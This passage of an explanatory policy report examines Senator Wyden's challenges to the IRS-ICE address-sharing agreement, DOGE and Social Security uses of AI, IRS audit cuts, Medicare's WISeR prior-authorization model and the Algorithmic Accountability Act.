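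To process so many names, the IRS wrote an automated matching procedure with two routes. One was used when ICE supplied a Social Security or other taxpayer number. If the number and name matched IRS records, the computer released the address on file without comparing it with the one from ICE. It checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a ZIP code. This route produced 42,695 of the matches, or 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

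Without a taxpayer number, the name and address both had to match exactly. This test was too strict to be reliable, as TIGTA found that it treated "AVENUE" and "AVE" as different addresses. With a taxpayer number, the procedure accepted entries resembling "no address provided" followed by 99999, a ZIP code that does not exist.

### The court rulings

The government won an early ruling on May 12, 2025, when a judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, a case brought by immigrant and community groups. The IRS had not yet sent any addresses. The judge ruled that the agreement did not violate the tax code, because Section 6103(i)(2) allows the IRS to release an address in response to a valid request.

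Kollar-Kotelly reached a different result on November 21 in *Center for Taxpayer Rights*, because she was examining what the IRS had actually done. She found that the transfer was probably unlawful and that the IRS had abandoned its earlier strict confidentiality policy without explaining why. The government argued that an officer could be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at agency data. Kollar-Kotelly held that the phrase does not cover someone who only passes information along. She barred further sharing except in "strict compliance" with Section 6103(i)(2), so ICE can still request an address for a genuine criminal case.

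That order did not apply to ICE, which was not a party to the case. On February 5, 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent department from viewing or using the addresses they had already received (Talwani 2026, *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*).

Six days later the IRS admitted that some of ICE's requests had contained incomplete addresses. It estimated that this affected less than 5 percent of the 47,289 people, or at most about 2,400. TIGTA had already raised the problem in November and December 2025, and the IRS had notified the Department of Homeland Security on January 23.

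On February 24 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the ruling for the government in *Centro*. Edwards, writing for the court, found the statute "clear" and rejected the argument that Congress had not meant it to be used for addresses alone or on a large scale. Attorney General Pam Bondi called the decision "a crucial victory", the Washington Examiner reported. But the court considered only the text of the agreement and said it was not ruling on anything the agencies had done since.

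Two days later Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. Her figure covers everyone matched by taxpayer number. The law requires a request to include the taxpayer's address, but the IRS had released these records without checking that ICE had supplied one. She wrote that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses*.

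Most of the requests probably contained a plausible address, but the IRS never checked whether it belonged to the taxpayer. The figure of 42,695 therefore doesn't show how many times the IRS identified the wrong person or ICE left out an address. Kollar-Kotelly made the finding in a preliminary order while her injunction was on appeal.

The D.C. Circuit upheld her injunction on September 8, 2026. It found that the matching procedure probably broke the law both by not requiring a real address and by not limiting disclosure to people directly engaged in each investigation. The government had argued that there was no policy for a court to review. At the hearing, Judge Patricia Millett, who had joined the *Centro* decision, cited the IRS's own sworn account of the procedure and said, "Don't tell us this policy doesn't exist", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution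 Questioned by Appeals Court*. The two rulings are consistent because the agreement is lawful on its face but the IRS did not follow it.

The government's appeal against the Massachusetts order is still pending, as far as is publicly known. At a hearing on October 7, First Circuit judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. Both blocks therefore appear to remain in place as of December 2026.

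These rulings only partly vindicate Wyden's objection to bulk requests. Section 6103(i)(2) does not limit how many people a request can cover, and the D.C. Circuit declined to add a limit. But in practice ICE would need to connect each address to a real investigation and an investigator working on it, which is very hard for 1.28 million people at once.

### The effect on tax revenue

Wyden also argued that the agreement would cost the government money, because immigrants who feared deportation would stop filing returns. The April 9 letter cited a Yale Budget Lab estimate of $25 billion in lost revenue in 2026 and $313 billion over ten years. The lab published this forecast the day after Bessent signed the agreement, before anyone could measure how taxpayers would react. The letter also mentioned projections that taxpayers were paying $500 billion less that year, and said lost confidence "could"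 explain part of the drop. The article it cited was about cuts to IRS staff and audits, which could also reduce revenue.

The Center for Taxpayer Rights gave the court some direct evidence of a chilling effect, saying that interest in its free services had fallen significantly. This made the risk credible enough for Kollar-Kotelly to act on, but it cannot show how many people stopped filing or how much tax they would have paid.

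### The watchdog report and the call for prosecutions

On January 29, 2026, Wyden and ten other senators sent Bessent, who was also acting IRS commissioner, 12 questions about the transfer. They asked how many ICE employees the June request had named, which officials had approved the release, and whether anyone had retrieved or destroyed the addresses. In the letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they also asked whether senior officials had resigned to avoid liability. Melanie Krause, then acting commissioner, and Kathleen Walters, the chief privacy officer, had left around the time of the agreement.

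The IRS said in a February court filing that ICE and the Department of Homeland Security had confirmed they would not use the addresses while the lawsuits continued.

TIGTA's June 4 report also raised a security concern. In November 2023, an IRS review had found weaknesses in how ICE protected tax data received through the Justice Department. ICE then missed three deadlines for reporting how it would fix them. In July 2025 it submitted a plan without completion dates and told the IRS that it instructed its staff not to receive tax data directly. The IRS sent ICE the 47,289 addresses the following month. By May 2026, ICE had not provided its next update. TIGTA made no recommendations, partly because of the pending lawsuits, and did not examine whether the agreement was legal.

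Wyden responded that ICE had been "mishandling this data from the earliest days of Trump's second term" and that the agreement was "designed to paper over widespread violations". "Those responsible for violating the law should face prosecution," he said in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement on IRS Data Sharing with ICE, New Watchdog Report* (2026). TIGTA, however, warned only of a "potential risk" that ICE would fail to protect the addresses, and did not find that ICE had misused them. The security problems and two of the three missed deadlines also dated from before Trump returned to office.

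A prosecution would have to prove that an official willfully broke the law. The best evidence of willfulness is the decision to go around the lawyer who had refused the previous request, and that decision deserves investigation. But a judge had recently upheld the agreement, and another IRS official had approved the release, so anyone charged could plausibly claim to have acted in good faith. That defense would be much weaker if the data were released this way again. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the D.C. Circuit, in its September ruling, said the IRS was "on notice twice over" about the legal defects and warned of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for willful disclosure.

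## AI in benefits, tax audits and program cuts

While Wyden and others argued over access to federal records, DOGE was reportedly using AI to analyze some of them. In February 2025, two people familiar with its work told the Washington Post that DOGE staff had put sensitive Education Department data into AI software to look for spending to cut. The data included personal details of people who manage grants, according to the Post's story, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *Elon Musk’s DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*. The staff used the software through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and planned to examine spending at many other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

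A department spokesperson told MeriTalk that "there is nothing inappropriate or nefarious going on" and that the DOGE staff were federal employees with the necessary clearances. The response did not address whether the staff had put the data through AI.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE was analyzing federal data with a customized version of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Two sources said DOGE staff had told Homeland Security officials to use Grok before the department had approved it, but a department spokesperson denied that DOGE staff had done so. Reuters could not determine what data DOGE had given the chatbot, according to InnovationAus' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said Musk could have broken a criminal conflict-of-interest law if he took part in decisions to use Grok,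 but not if staff had promoted it without him.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows that an AI system decided what to cut. The privacy risk would depend partly on whether the software's suppliers could keep the data or train their models on it, and the reports do not establish whether they could.

Wyden appears to have said little in public about either one. He signed a February 6 letter, led by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, about DOGE's access to student loan records. The press release, *Wyden, Merkley Launch Probe into DOGE's Interference with Department of Education* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2025), mentions the Post's AI story in one sentence and otherwise covers access and privacy. Warren, Schumer and Senator Mazie Hirono sent a separate letter about a DOGE proposal to replace student aid call centers with chatbots, according to the Office of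 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

Representative Don Beyer and 47 other House Democrats made the most detailed challenge in a letter dated April 16, 2025, which Wyden did not sign (Office of Representative Beyer, 2025). They supported lawful uses of AI in government but asked the White House budget director to stop using any system that lacked federal security approval. They also asked whether AI had made or recommended any decision about contracts, funding or federal jobs.

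### Social Security phone lines

Wyden has been more specific about Social Security. In April 2025 the agency announced that it would hold benefit claims made by phone for three days while an algorithm checked the caller's background for signs of fraud. In a June 24 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), Wyden, Warren, Kirsten Gillibrand and Bernie Sanders cited a report by the news site Nextgov that the check had identified two of more than 110,000 claims as potentially fraudulent and slowed claims processing by 25 percent. The agency changed the policy in mid-May, after Nextgov's story, according to Government Executive's *Senate Democrats want more information on SSA’s use of AI*.

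A rate of two claims in 110,000 doesn't prove that phone fraud is that rare, since the algorithm may have missed some. But it is a very weak justification for delaying so many people, and the senators said the agency had given them no evidence that its earlier fraud checks were inadequate. Much of the delay probably came from the policy decision to hold every claim rather than from a failure of AI.

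The senators also complained about a chatbot that the agency added to its national phone line in April and planned to extend to 1,200 field offices by August. Callers reported that it answered questions they had not asked, or hung up before answering theirs. In one recording, a caller repeatedly asked for a human agent without success. The senators wanted to know how the chatbot determined that it had answered a question, and what the agency had measured before expanding it.

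An agency spokesperson replied that the AI "simply matches the words the customer speaks with frequently asked questions" and does not write the answers. The spokesperson told Government Executive that the agency analyzed the AI's performance daily and that background noise or a bad connection could affect the results. If the AI does not write the answers, it is less likely to invent rules about someone's benefits. But this does not resolve the complaint, because software that matches a caller to the wrong question will still give the wrong answer.

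The letter called the agency "ill-equipped to develop and deploy AI" and warned of bigger mistakes in higher-risk work. The phone problems support the letter's criticism of the rushed launch, but they provide little evidence of how well the agency uses AI elsewhere, such as in disability claims.

### Tax audits and the "AI boom"

Wyden was concerned that AI would be used to justify having fewer IRS auditors. In spring 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that losing revenue agents, who audit large businesses and wealthy taxpayers, would not reduce tax collection because the IRS could rely on "smarter IT" and "this AI boom".

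Wyden and nine other senators disputed this in a letter of January 26, 2026, published by the Senate Finance Committee. By then, the IRS had lost 26 percent of its revenue agents. Nearly all the people overseeing a new unit for auditing the 75 largest partnerships, including hedge funds, had quit. The senators predicted that the IRS would do fewer of these difficult audits and rely more on "correspondence audits" of lower-income taxpayers, which take place by mail and need less expertise.

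The audit rates in the letter are limited evidence. They come from the IRS's 2024 data book, so they describe the agency before the staff cuts, and the letter gives no current rate for people earning more than $1 million. The IRS examined 0.7 percent of returns from low-income taxpayers who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes, compared with 0.6 percent of returns from people earning $500,000 to $1 million and 0.02 percent of partnership returns.

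The senators' historical comparison is more persuasive. Between 2010 and 2021, IRS enforcement staff fell by roughly 30 percent and the audit rate for millionaires fell by 77 percent. Bessent could reasonably respond that the IRS did not have today's AI then, but the administration had proposed cutting the agency's technology funding by 37 percent, and its IT staff had already shrunk by about a quarter. Both make it harder to see how the IRS would build and supervise the tools meant to replace its auditors.

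The letter also warned of bias. When choosing which earned income tax credit claims to audit, the IRS had selected Black taxpayers at three to five times the rate of others. An AI system trained on past audits could repeat that pattern unless the agency tested for it.

Wyden did not rule out using AI in audits. The letter asked which tasks it could take over, how well it would have to perform before the IRS could safely employ fewer agents, and whether any trial had compared it with agents on complex cases. Such a trial would be the best evidence for Bessent's claim, and audit rates for 2025 and 2026 would help test the senators' prediction.

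### How WISeR decides a request

The dispute over Medicare, the federal health program mainly for people over 65, concerns decisions about individual patients. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model extends prior authorization to more than a dozen procedures. In prior authorization, an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Traditional Medicare has required this for only a few services.

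CMS chose procedures that it considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds, electrical nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. It excluded emergency care. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a doctor or other provider can:

- ask the company for approval before treating the patient
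- send the request to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which forwards it to the company
- treat the patient first and submit a claim, which the company reviews before Medicare pays.

The company normally has three days to answer a request sent to it directly, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. If it approves, Medicare will generally pay. If it refuses, the provider can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A provider who goes ahead without approval can appeal after Medicare denies the claim.

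Wyden said seniors did not need "even more AI denying the care they need", according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Senate Democrats Take Action to Roll Back Trump AI Care Denial*. That does not match the program's rules. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically where possible, but a human clinician must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. This rule limits AI's role but does not show how much influence AI has in practice, since a clinician could still rely heavily on the software's suggestions. The clinician also works for the company, not Medicare, and the regional contractor pays or denies the claim based on the company's decision.

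### Paying companies from the savings

Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. WISeR companies instead earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request or reject a claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refused request on the average cost of the service in that region, then adjusts the payment for the company's accuracy and speed.

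The American Hospital Association said companies would receive 10 to 20 percent of the savings and called this a "perverse incentive", according to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance professionals. A company would earn roughly $1,000 to $2,000, before other adjustments, for refusing a service that costs Medicare $10,000 on average.

CMS has tried to counter this incentive. A company earns at most one payment per patient for a given service, bears the cost of reviewing repeat requests, and loses its payment if an appeal or a new request overturns the denial. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the program. But unless an audit finds the mistake, a company keeps the money when a patient or doctor gives up on seeking care that Medicare should have covered. Wyden's objection to companies profiting from denials is therefore stronger than the claim that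 AI makes the denials, and it would apply equally if the companies used no AI.

### The first year of WISeR

Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that early in the program, between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable denials. Genzeon, the New Jersey company, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. It took responsibility for the backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS told Virtix Health, the Washington state company, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following program guidance. Zyter, the Arizona company, blamed technical problems after a rushed start.

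The letters came to light through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) said in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages showed widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. Hanson reported that, in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that once took about two weeks to complete. Doctors and patients told Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, that the trial was "horrendous", while federal officials said prior authorization could reduce fraud and contain costs.

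This is good evidence of delay. It is much weaker evidence that patients permanently lost care they needed, because complaints and a small survey cannot show how often that happened. Late letters and a portal that opened late also do not show that AI made poor medical judgments.

In November researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found an immediate and significant drop in the use of services that WISeR covers, according to Brown's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Such a drop would occur if doctors had been providing unnecessary treatment, but also if the paperwork discouraged useful treatment. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know what happened to the patients who went without the services.

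The financial stakes may be smaller than either side implies. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicted a modest effect in the first year because relatively few patients use these services. Skin substitutes make up the vast majority of the spending, and spending on them has grown largely because of rising prices, which prior authorization does not directly affect.

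### The attempt to repeal WISeR

Wyden, Gillibrand and Richard Blumenthal led a call for CMS to halt the WISeR program in September 2025, before it began. That December, Wyden joined Gillibrand and Patty Murray in introducing a bill to prohibit it. Senate Democrats also asked GAO whether the notice that created the program was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a fast way to overturn new regulations.

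The health department argued that the notice was only guidance. On May 12, 2026, GAO disagreed, finding that the new procedures could affect whether Medicare paid a claim and so substantially affected patients and providers. The decision opened a 60-day period in which senators could force a vote, but it did not address whether WISeR was good policy.

Wyden then introduced a resolution to repeal the program. On July 16 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking it up (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). The vote followed party lines, according to Olsen's *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026). Even if both chambers had passed the resolution, President Trump could have vetoed it.

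Some Republicans also oppose WISeR. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the program. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left WISeR running. Hanson noted that this law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance before Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

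### The earlier letters with Mike Crapo

Wyden's doubts about government AI predate the Trump administration's return and were once bipartisan. As chair of the Senate Finance Committee, he wrote to several agencies with Mike Crapo, then its senior Republican. In the committee's *Wyden, Crapo Press Federal Agencies on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Wyden said AI offered "exciting opportunities to better serve the American people" but warned against leaving it unchecked. In their letter to the customs agency, the senators acknowledged that AI could speed up lawful trade and help catch cheats, and asked how the agency found and corrected bias.

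In August 2024, Senators Wyden and Crapo wrote to the Social Security Administration about its use of AI. The agency had used AI for more than 20 years, including to speed up some disability claims and identify possible fraud. The senators said AI could not solve all the agency's problems and asked for strong rules that "clarify the role of human discretion", according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Crapo Seek Details on AI Safeguards in Social Security*.

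Wyden's position has changed less than the tone of the later letters suggests. The June 2025 letter about the phone lines cited the 2024 letter and repeated that AI can be "a helpful tool". Its demand for testing before launch and the IRS letter's questions about bias both follow from the earlier concerns. WISeR is less closely connected to those concerns, because its rules require human review of refusals and the 2024 letter did not address companies that profit from refusals. Crapo did not sign the later letters about the phone lines or audits.

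### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

On June 25, 2025, the day after the phone-line letter, Wyden introduced a bill that would require large companies to study the effects of their automated decisions. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) covers decisions that significantly affect whether people can get things like healthcare, housing, jobs and loans, or what they cost. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would write the detailed rules.

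A company would have to assess a system before and after putting it into use. It would test the system's accuracy, compare results by race, sex, age and other traits, and examine whether people could appeal a decision or opt out. It would also have to try to reduce any serious harms it found. The company would send the FTC an annual summary but could keep the full assessment private.

The bill would mainly apply to companies with more than $50 million in average annual receipts or $250 million in equity value, and to those that use data on more than a million people for automated decisions. It could also cover smaller companies that supply them with automated decision systems. The FTC would have two years to issue the rules, which would take effect two years later.

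The bill does not cover federal agencies. It applies to a "person, partnership, or corporation" under the FTC's jurisdiction, so it would not require the Social Security Administration to assess its chatbot or the IRS to assess software that selects returns for audit. Because the companies that review WISeR requests make decisions about healthcare, the bill might cover some of them if they are large enough and the FTC's rules apply to work for Medicare.
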